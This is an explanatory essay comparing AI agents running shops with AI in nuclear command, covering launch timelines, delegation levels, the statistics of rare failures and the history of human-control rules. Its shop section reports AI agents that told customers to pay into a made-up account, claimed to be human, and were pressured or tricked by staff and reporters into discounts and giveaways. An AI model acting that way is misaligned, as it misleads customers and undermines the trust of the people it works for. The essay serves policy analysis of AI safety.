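# AI in shops and in nuclear command: the case against giving AI control of high-stakes decisions

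## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where AI could enter

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each needs a way to detect an attack, decide on a reply and get the order to the people who fire the weapons. Specialists call the people, procedures, sensors and links that do this work nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), all nine are also investing in military artificial intelligence (AI). Some armed forces now use the same general-purpose AI models that answer customers' questions and run small shops.

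No state has publicly given an AI the authority to launch a nuclear weapon, and just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep such decisions in human hands. The current dispute is about using AI in the rest of the process, in the software that detects missiles, sorts intelligence, drafts options and carries messages to and from the person who decides. How much that software matters depends on how the process works and how little time it allows. The American process is the best known because the United States publishes far more about its system than any other state does.

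### From sensor to missile

The US system grew piece by piece over seventy years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the standard the whole system must meet, which planners call "always/never": the weapons must always fire when the president orders it, and never without that order or by accident. These requirements conflict because much of what makes a launch quick and certain in war also makes a mistaken launch easier.

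If Russia launched a missile from a silo, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engine within minutes, and ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere would then track it in mid-flight. Warning crews in Colorado and Nebraska would have three minutes from the first satellite and radar reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack. These crews are well practised, because they have to assess at least one civilian or military launch every day. The three-minute figure and most of the timings below come from Blair (2018), *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Bruce Blair was a Princeton researcher who co-founded Global Zero, a movement against nuclear weapons, so these are an outsider's estimates, and they are eight years old.

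If the threat looks real, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. The head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear operations, explains the options. Admiral Richard Correll has led it since December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In the worst case, the briefing lasts 30 seconds and the president then has six minutes or less to decide. Nobody else on the call has a veto, and the defence secretary does not have to confirm the order. Some of them may miss the call. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents, such as North Korean missile launches, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes only the president and the STRATCOM commander were left to deal with the problem.

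The options come from a book of prepared war plans in the "football", a satchel that a military aide keeps near the president. Forces can execute a prepared plan within minutes, while a new one could take hours or days. The president then has to prove their identity, which takes seconds. According to War on the Rocks, an online journal of strategy, a duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters and the president gives the matching response from a laminated card, the "biscuit".

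The command centre then sends the order straight to the crews, which takes a couple of minutes. The message is shorter than a tweet and contains the plan, the starting time, a code that unlocks the weapons, and another code that must match one in the crews' safe. Crews of silo-based Minuteman missiles can finish their checklist in a little more than a minute, and as many as 400 missiles could be in the air less than five minutes after the president gave the order. Submarines would need about fifteen minutes. Bombers already on alert would need about eight hours to come near their targets. If a general tried to cancel the order once the crews had it, the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late.

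A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Blair's worst-case figures (three minutes to assess, half a minute to brief, six to decide, and five to launch the silo missiles) add up to 14.5 minutes. That excludes the time before the first satellite report and the time to get the president to a telephone. There is perhaps a quarter of an hour of slack if the missile comes from Russia, and none if it comes from a nearby submarine.

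Experts disagree about whether the president has to decide before the warheads land. US submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so a president could wait, see what had happened and reply later. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts therefore see nothing inherently dangerous in also having a fast option. But General Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces whom Blair quotes, said that the military had built a system that drove the president "invariably" towards launching before the first warhead landed.

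Neighbouring states have even less time. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart. A missile on an efficient arc over that range flies for roughly √(2R/g), where R is the distance and g the acceleration of gravity. That gives about 380 seconds, or a little over six minutes, plus a short powered climb. The American sequence takes about twice as long. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) explains that India's published doctrine does not depend on launching before an incoming missile lands. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, although it keeps the option of a nuclear reply to a major biological or chemical attack. Only a Political Council under the prime minister can authorise their use, and the government approves alternative chains of command for retaliation. Under such a doctrine, a chain of command that survives the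 first strike matters more than a few extra minutes of warning.

### Five functions, and what an error would cost in each

The Pentagon divides the work of nuclear command into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. AI could be used in all five, but a mistake would do much more harm in some than in others.

Force management covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. At a 2025 symposium covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force proposed AI tools that use past failures to predict new ones, so that technicians can repair equipment before it breaks. A wrong prediction might leave a radio link or a missile out of service. That would weaken the "always" half of the standard, but in peacetime technicians have days to find the fault.

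Planning means writing and revising the war plans. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, said in November 2024 that he would like to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. A flaw in a plan can go unnoticed until a president picks it. A planner has to know, in Blair's example, that Minuteman missiles bound for North Korea would have to fly over Russia, which might mistake them for an attack on itself. A program that ranked options by speed and didn't account for this risk would put a dangerous one at the top.

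Early warning is part of situation monitoring, the collection and assessment of information about forces and events. Software can compare more sensor data than any crew, and faster. But it can report an attack that is not happening, which starts the six-minute clock. It can also miss a real attack, which uses up the time for a reply and may let the attack kill the people who would have ordered one.

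The Pentagon uses "decision-making" to mean the assessment, review and consultation that come before an order. At this stage, an AI could summarise the intelligence, compare the options or forecast how the enemy would respond. Its errors would be hard to spot because the advice would be well written and a president with six minutes to decide cannot ask where each sentence of a briefing came from.

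Force direction means carrying out decisions, including decisions to stop an attack or disable a weapon. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told the same symposium that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the "shooter". Software that only chooses the path could do serious harm by delaying an order or a cancellation. If it could also compose orders and had access to the codes, a fault or an intruder could produce an order that nobody gave. The risk of such an order therefore depends heavily on whether engineers keep the codes out of the software's reach.

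### How much to delegate

The five functions show where an AI might be used, but its authority there could fall at any of six levels. At the lowest level, it handles logistics, such as scheduling repairs and ordering parts. The second is analysis, where it sorts images and intercepted signals for people to interpret. The third is warning, where it reports that an attack is probably under way, and the fourth is advice, where it proposes or ranks responses. At the fifth level, it carries out a leader's order by sending commands to the weapons with no crew in between. At the highest level, it decides whether to launch. Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had died, is the best-known attempt to move towards that level.

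The ladder ranks programs by authority, which does not exactly match how dangerous they are. A program on the fifth rung acts only after a human decision, whereas one on the third rung, which has no authority over any weapon, could set off the whole sequence with a false report.

Officials usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person selects or authorises the action, as with a missile crew that waits for a valid order. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when an air-defence battery fires at incoming rockets and its operator can veto the action. A human is out of the loop if nobody can step in, as with a naval mine.

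SIPRI points out that states have not agreed on these definitions. Some officials dislike the word "loop" itself. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, argues that the word suggests a person supervising a weapon all the way to impact, which is often impossible. Saalman notes that the directive instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". For nuclear weapons, however, the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does use the term, promising a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use.

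The word "informing" appears to cover advice and warning, but the promise does not specify what the human must do at those stages. Officers at the 2025 symposium described the human's role differently. Neuman described it as making sure that the data are right, while Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara meant the president's decision to use the weapon. A state could keep a human in charge of that decision but remove the human who checks the data, without breaking any promise about who decides. A person in either role may also accept whatever the machine produces, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

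### Four kinds of software

The word "AI" covers programs that work and fail in different ways. Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote, so the same input always gives the same output and an engineer can trace why. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, missile-warning systems rely on this kind of software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result. Rule-based software is vulnerable to events that its programmers did not foresee.

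A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following a list of written rules. Engineers might show it many images with and without missile launchers, and it adjusts its internal settings until it can tell them apart. It can pick out patterns too subtle for anyone to write down. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, stresses that people find it hard to understand how such a system reached its answer, and that there is very little data from nuclear crises to train it on. A classifier that learned from peacetime, or from other kinds of crises, may misread a nuclear one.

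Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and generate new text, could condense a hundred reports into a page or draft a set of options. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, judged them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. John Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who is not hostile to AI and once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using it to find objects in imagery. The models have improved a good deal since he wrote, which probably weakens his objection that they are brittle more than his objection that they are opaque.

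An agent is usually a language model with access to tools. It can run programs, send messages or change settings without asking a person at each step. An agent in a shop might reorder stock, and one in a military network might move data between systems or reroute traffic. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on what an agent does will be much harder than giving it a task. The difference between a language model and an agent is mostly a set of permissions, so a headquarters that adopts a model to help with drafting could later turn it into an agent without buying anything new.

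### What nuclear states use today

Published accounts of present use seem to contradict each other. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Shanahan, in the same month, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Most of the conflict disappears if Mishra and Reiner are counting rule-based software and Shanahan means modern machine learning (ML). Some of it remains, because in March 2025 Cotton had told Congress of opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which sounds very much like an intention.

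In the United States, the documented uses are mostly on the lower rungs. Besides the rule-based warning software, they include Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Operators previously had to use separate systems for this data. Saalman adds the agency that maintains US warheads, which has published a strategy for using AI to design, manufacture and inspect them, and the national laboratories, which use models from OpenAI. Two analysts, Scharre and Depp, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the military is also bringing AI into the cyber defence of NC3. In their view, nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which has concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and which used AI for intelligence and planning in its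 recent operations in Iran.

Neuman's message routing and Cotton's two-minute options are capabilities that officers have said they want, and neither man claimed to have them. Cotton made a point of saying that STRATCOM has no equivalent of the WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

China has published much less. Its November 2025 white paper lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it is building, but doesn't say what part AI plays in them. Saalman collects technical, media and industry reports that point to AI in the guidance of the DF-26 missile and hypersonic gliders, and in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. These reports are weaker evidence than an official document. Chinese academics write at length about AI in nuclear warning and command, but they draw heavily on American sources, so their papers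 are a poor guide to what China has fielded. Saalman says only that AI would "ostensibly" help China's missile force sift its data faster. She found that Indian officials refuse to discuss the subject.

The public record is thinnest on Russia, which Saalman's survey does not cover. The Soviet-era Perimeter system shows that Moscow was once willing to automate part of a retaliatory strike, but it is not evidence that Russian command uses machine learning today. Poseidon, the long-range nuclear torpedo that Vladimir Putin unveiled in 2018, would have to steer itself across an ocean, but only after people had ordered its launch. Any firmer claim about AI in Russia's warning centres is conjecture.

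AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear system. Shanahan considers this indirect route "all but certain". An image classifier in an ordinary intelligence unit might label a row of trucks as missile launchers. An analyst might then ask a language model to summarise the week's reports, and the summary might go into an assessment that STRATCOM reads during a crisis. The president would have no way of knowing that AI had been used. Shanahan wants US security leaders to require people, at a minimum, to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that inform nuclear options.

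## Why a shop can tolerate AI errors that nuclear command cannot

A shop can tolerate AI errors because the losses are small and the company can usually reverse them. The company also has many earlier cases to learn from, it finds out about most errors quickly, and the people it harms can get redress. Nuclear command differs on all five points. The same language model may handle refunds for a retailer and condense reports for an intelligence unit, although some suppliers restrict military use. People may take its success in business as a reason to trust it in a military headquarters, but the five differences would remain even if models became much better at running shops.

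### What failed in the shops, and what it cost

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It also spent a night and a morning claiming to be a human in a blue blazer, and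 Anthropic never established why.

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, then gave the shop newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

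Adding a second AI agent to manage the shopkeeper helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and, in Anthropic's view, shared many of its blind spots. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

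The newest trial, which is larger, began in April 2026, when Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco called Andon Market. It gave $100,000 and instructions to make a profit to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four months later the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the rent is $7,500 a month, which would explain about half of the loss if the accounts include it. New boutiques with human managers often lose money too, and Andon Labs had no human-run shop for comparison.

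The individual errors are better evidence of poor management. Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before, but The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna did not apply it until Andon Labs told it to search its own records. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to an account by the local news site SFGATE that said the shop was still losing money fast.

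A Canadian case decided who pays when a company's chatbot is wrong. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights and asked the airline to refund the difference between that and the reduced fare. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading and noted the problem so it could update the software, but it refused the refund, arguing that it was not liable for information from a chatbot.

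In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". It held the company responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular, though the reasoning on liability would presumably cover them.

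### Five differences between the jobs

Lawsuits aside, the most Andon Labs can lose on its boutique is the $100,000 budget and three years' rent, which comes to $270,000. Losses in nuclear command have no such limit, because a mistaken launch could start a full nuclear war.

Most retail errors can also be reversed. After nine months, Starbucks dropped an AI inventory system that had miscounted stock and slowed down baristas, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*. Some harms, such as an unfair dismissal, are harder to repair, but a company can still offer the job back or pay compensation, whereas nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch.

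Retailers have many past cases to learn from. The Chinese retailer JD.com said its AI shopping assistant drew nearly 80 million users during a month-long sales festival, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test*. Companies can also learn from each other's failures. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, and its entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) covers Andon Market. Andon Labs set out to collect failures. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said on a podcast, as quoted by Observer, "The parts where it does not work, that is fine", because they show how far away full automation is. By contrast, states have used nuclear weapons in war only twice, in August 1945, when one country had them. There has never been a nuclear exchange to learn from,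 and governments keep secret much of what they know about their own near misses.

Feedback in a shop usually arrives while it is still useful. At a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. Staff told it that they couldn't cook them, and when it suggested the high-speed oven, they said the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026). People would also soon find out whether a missile warning was real, but by then a president who believed it might already have launched the silo missiles. People may never learn whether the advice a president followed in a crisis was right. If the enemy backs down after a threat, nobody can tell whether it would have backed down anyway.

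Moffatt got redress from a tribunal, although the order came fifteen months after the first flight booking. The staff at Andon Market are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, and the company told reporters that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Redress also gives a company a reason to fix its software before the next claim. The victims of a mistaken launch would mostly be dead, and many would be citizens of another country. No court could compensate them, and the threat of a later lawsuit is a poor incentive for a government that might not survive the war.

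### Why the average loss is a poor guide

A retailer can put a price on its chatbot's errors. Suppose the chatbot handles one million conversations, gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs an average refund of $20. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × $20 = $200,000,

or 20 cents a conversation. If the errors are independent and each refund is close to $20, the actual bill will be very near that figure. The number of errors has a standard deviation of about 100, so 95% of the time the total will fall between roughly $196,000 and $204,000. The retailer can put that in its budget and compare it with the wages of human staff. A shared fault, such as one wrong refund policy that every customer sees, makes the bill harder to predict. The company can still correct the text and pay what it owes.

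The same multiplication gives a misleading answer for nuclear command. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a mistaken launch, and the resulting war would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year, far fewer than die on the roads of most large countries. But almost every year would have no deaths, and one might have 100 million. A retailer can rely on its average because it makes thousands of errors every year, so the good and bad luck cancel out. A state can't rely on its average in this way, because a single error could cause all the deaths at once.

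Some people would still judge the system by its average loss, multiplying the chance of a mistaken launch by the number of deaths it would cause. To do that, they need to know the chance. If it is one in a thousand each year and a launch would kill 100 million people, the expected loss is 100,000 deaths a year. Yet the system would have a 99% chance of getting through its first decade without a mistaken launch, and its operators could not tell from that record whether they had this system or one a thousand times safer.

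### How many trials it would take

If a system has no failures in n independent, representative trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without failing, and setting that chance to 5% gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure.

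JD.com's assistant could gather three million conversations in a day or two. American missile-warning crews assess at least one launch a day, and at that pace three million assessments would take about 8,200 years. The most important decision is whether to fire back during an actual nuclear attack. There have been no trials of that decision, and even three million assessments would be the wrong trials for it, since nearly all would be of satellite launches and missile tests in peacetime.

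### Simulated wars and untested presidents

Supporters of military AI can raise two good objections to this arithmetic. First, software can run through millions of simulated crises in the time it takes to organize one exercise for officers. Second, no president has been tested in a real nuclear war either, so it seems unfair to require three million trials for a machine and none for the person it would advise or replace.

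Simulation can supply enough trials, but they may be neither independent nor representative. Three million runs that vary the details of twenty scenarios are closer to twenty trials than to three million. No one can check whether the scenarios resemble a real nuclear crisis closely enough, because there is so little experience to compare them with. A system that passed every simulated run could therefore still miss the target. If one real crisis in a thousand contains something the designers left out, and the system fails in a tenth of those, its failure rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the target. Wargames in which language models play the leaders have the same limitation.

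Even a vending business was hard to simulate accurately. Andon Labs had built a simulated one, Vending-Bench, before it stocked a real refrigerator. Real customers then proposed the onion contract, and one employee convinced the shopkeeper that a colleague named Mihir had been elected its chief executive. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far". Engineers could add each surprise to the simulation and try again. Nuclear planners would have to anticipate the surprises, while an enemy looked for the ones they missed.

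The point about presidents is harder to answer. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and no state has started a nuclear war by mistake in the 77 years since. If each year counts as one trial, the rule of three puts the rate below about 4% a year. The record is therefore compatible with an average of one mistaken nuclear war every 26 years, and it falls far short of showing that human command is safe.

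The real record of nuclear command has some advantages over a simulated one. It includes false alarms that officers recognised in time. It also belongs to the present arrangement of people and machines, so a state that replaced the people would have to start a new record. Crews and advisers differ from one another, so one person may catch another's mistake. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, as the AI manager and shopkeeper nearly did with the onions.

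These replies do not prove that people are safer than software, because human command has not met the standard of one failure in a million either. The supporter is also right that simulation is useful. It can expose faults cheaply, and one serious failure may be enough to reject a system, though a clean run isn't enough to approve it. For narrow tasks that come up often, such as telling a satellite launch from a missile test, engineers can collect enough real trials to support modest claims. But nobody can currently show that an AI would make the launch decision more safely than people do, and a state that handed over the decision on a guess could not take it back after the first serious error.

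### What good service shows about the same model

A test result supports a claim only to the extent that the result would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose that a model fit to advise a nuclear commander has a 99% chance of serving customers well, and an unfit one has a 95% chance. Someone who sees a model serve customers well should then raise their estimate that it is fit from 50% to about 51%. The 99% and 95% figures are invented, but the real gap is probably small too, because refunds and stock orders rarely involve what makes command difficult, such as judging an ambiguous warning in three minutes while an enemy tries to deceive the model.

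Bad service is somewhat better evidence of how an AI would perform in nuclear command. A model that doesn't use its own attendance policy for months could also overlook a standing instruction in a military headquarters. But the second phase of Anthropic's shop experiment showed that better tools and procedures can fix many such faults, and newer models will probably run shops better than Luna does.

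Some qualities that please customers would be dangerous in an adviser. Anthropic suspects that many of its AI shopkeeper's errors came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to try to be nice to customers and give them too many discounts. A president leaning towards a nuclear launch would need an adviser willing to object, but a model with the same tendency might supply reasons to go ahead.

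The improved AI shopkeeper dealt well with customers who acted in good faith, but it was still easy to trick. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a vending machine in their newsroom, the reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to the account that Slashdot quotes. A foreign intelligence service would have far more time and money to spend on deceiving a military system than reporters working on a story. Even if the model had served customers well, a headquarters that wanted its advice would have to test it on military work, with skilled people trying to mislead it.

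## How human control became a rule of nuclear doctrine, 1945 to 2026

In 1945, American officials began making rules about who may use nuclear weapons. For decades they worried that a general might act without the president, an ally might seize a bomb, or an airman might have a breakdown, and their rules led to physical safeguards such as locks, keys and guarded vaults. Published nuclear policies did not mention AI until the 2020s. These newer rules are mostly statements in policy papers, and a few words can determine whether they cover only the order to fire or also the warning that leads to it.

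### Keeping the bomb from the wrong people

President Truman had only loose control over the first atomic attacks. On 25 July 1945 the US Army's acting chief of staff ordered the air forces in the Pacific to drop one atomic bomb on Japan as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as they became ready. The crews that bombed Nagasaki on 9 August therefore needed no new decision from Truman. The next day General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Truman stopped the atomic bombing, and the chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on Groves's report that nobody was to release another bomb on Japan without the president's express authority.

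Congress then transferred custody of the weapons from the military to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, from January 1947. When the armed forces asked for them back in 1948, Truman refused. According to the diary of his defence secretary, James Forrestal, he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one. That September the National Security Council recorded that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons in a war.

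Civilian custody was a real obstacle because crews inserted the nuclear core of an early bomb only shortly before use, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept the cores. An officer could not start an atomic war without first getting a core from the civilians. Truman released nine cores to the Air Force in April 1951, during the Korean War. Over the following decade, the military argued that weapons in distant vaults were no use against a surprise attack, and designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, so the Commission could no longer store the two separately. By the early 1960s, the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

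President Eisenhower also worried that an attack on Washington might kill everyone who could order a reply. In 1957 he authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, an arrangement known as pre-delegation, and he approved detailed instructions in 1959. It applied when an attack was under way and there was no time to reach the president or a successor. In January 1961 the incoming national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a large Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy kept the arrangement anyway, and President Johnson narrowed it in 1968. Pre-delegation still left the decision to people, although they were unelected. It belongs to the "always" half of the always/never standard, while custody belongs to the "never" half.

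Bombers raised a different problem. They had to take off on a warning or risk being destroyed on the ground, but the warning might be false. By 1958 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, had a procedure first called "fail safe" and later "positive control". Crews flew towards the Soviet Union as far as a set point outside its airspace, then turned back unless they received a coded order to go on. If the radio failed, they came home. SAC could therefore launch its bombers on doubtful evidence without committing the country to war, although the Soviet Union complained at the United Nations that such flights might start one. A ballistic missile could not be recalled, so as missiles replaced bombers, the safeguards had to work before launch.

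One of these is the two-person rule. In 1958 Fred Iklé and two colleagues at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, studied what a single disturbed or reckless person could do with a nuclear weapon. They recommended requiring at least two people to arm a weapon, and also proposed coded locks. Under the rule the armed forces adopted, nobody may be alone with a weapon or its controls, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch capsule, the two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew, in another capsule, must send the same command before the missiles launch.

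The coded locks came from a worry that allies could use American nuclear weapons without permission. At the end of 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in some places with a single American sentry to stop a foreign pilot from taking off. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, whether American or allied forces would carry them. The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps the weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code, so a thief, a rebellious ally or a deranged officer who had the bomb could not set it off without the code. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

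Practice did not always match the rule. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, later wrote that SAC set the missiles' unlocking code to eight zeros until 1977 so that the code could not delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. Britain trusted its officers more openly. Until 1998, Royal Air Force crews armed their nuclear bombs with a key much like a bicycle lock key. A British submarine crew needs no code from outside the boat to fire its missiles.

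Nobody designed these measures with computers in mind, but some of them also work against software. A coded lock stops a program as well as it stops an officer, provided the program cannot get the code. The two-person rule carries over less well, because it relies on two people who can each notice a mistake and refuse to go on, and two copies of one program would be a poor replacement for them. Custody and coded locks do not protect against a false warning, because a president who believes the warning is real will release the codes.

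### The first rules about machines

In December 1987 Congress barred federal agencies from supporting command systems that would let President Reagan's planned missile defences fire on rising missiles without an affirmative human decision. Full automation was tempting because the defences would have had only a few minutes to hit Soviet missiles while their engines were burning. The law applied only to missile defences, not to nuclear launches. People already checked nuclear warnings in practice, as a Soviet duty officer did when he discounted a satellite alarm in 1983, but those checks depended on military procedure and individual judgement.

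The Pentagon issued its first general rule, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who explains that this doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. For example, a person may assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. That standard suits a drone that searches for tanks, but applied to nuclear weapons it would leave open the most important question, which is what level of human judgment is appropriate.

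In 2021 a commission on AI and national security, set up by Congress and led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed that the United States and other key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, moved to the White House and suggested in mid-2021 that the government adopt such a policy. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview, that Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let AI make the decision. In his account, the policy got into the government's review of nuclear policy almost because officials had bigger things to worry about.

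Britain published first, promising in its June 2022 defence AI strategy that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. In August the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: those three, Russia and China. The three promised to keep humans involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review followed in October and promised to keep a human in the loop. These dates and wordings come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

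Pranay Vaddi, then a senior arms-control official at the White House, told ChinaTalk that Britain and France adopted versions of the American commitment after the review. His recollection doesn't quite fit the order of publication. The likely explanation is that the Pentagon gave Congress a classified version of the review in March 2022, seven months before it published one, so the allies could have seen the American sentence before the public did.

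### American law and policy since 2022

In October 2024 the Biden administration turned the promise into a rule for its own agencies. A framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25 forbade them to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear use. The next month, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

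*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act Congress passed in December 2024, declared it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It sought to protect the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The phrase "positive human actions" recalls the positive control of the bomber era, when no attack went ahead until someone actively ordered it.

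The provision is weaker than Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop it, suggests. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says it "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decision-making, with final authority firmly under human control. But Congress wrote "should not" rather than "shall not", and set no penalty, test or reporting duty. In the same section, it also welcomed AI in early-warning networks, strategic communications and planning, as long as the military takes particular care. Still, the section is law and has no expiry date, which makes it harder to withdraw than a line in a policy review.

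Congress seems to have added nothing on the subject in the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers provisions on missiles, bombers and new warheads, including a permanent requirement to keep at least 400 land-based missiles deployed, but none on AI. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, but none of those they call notable sets a rule for nuclear command. The closest is section 1061, which requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive on autonomous weapons. Both reviews are selective, so they may omit a minor provision.

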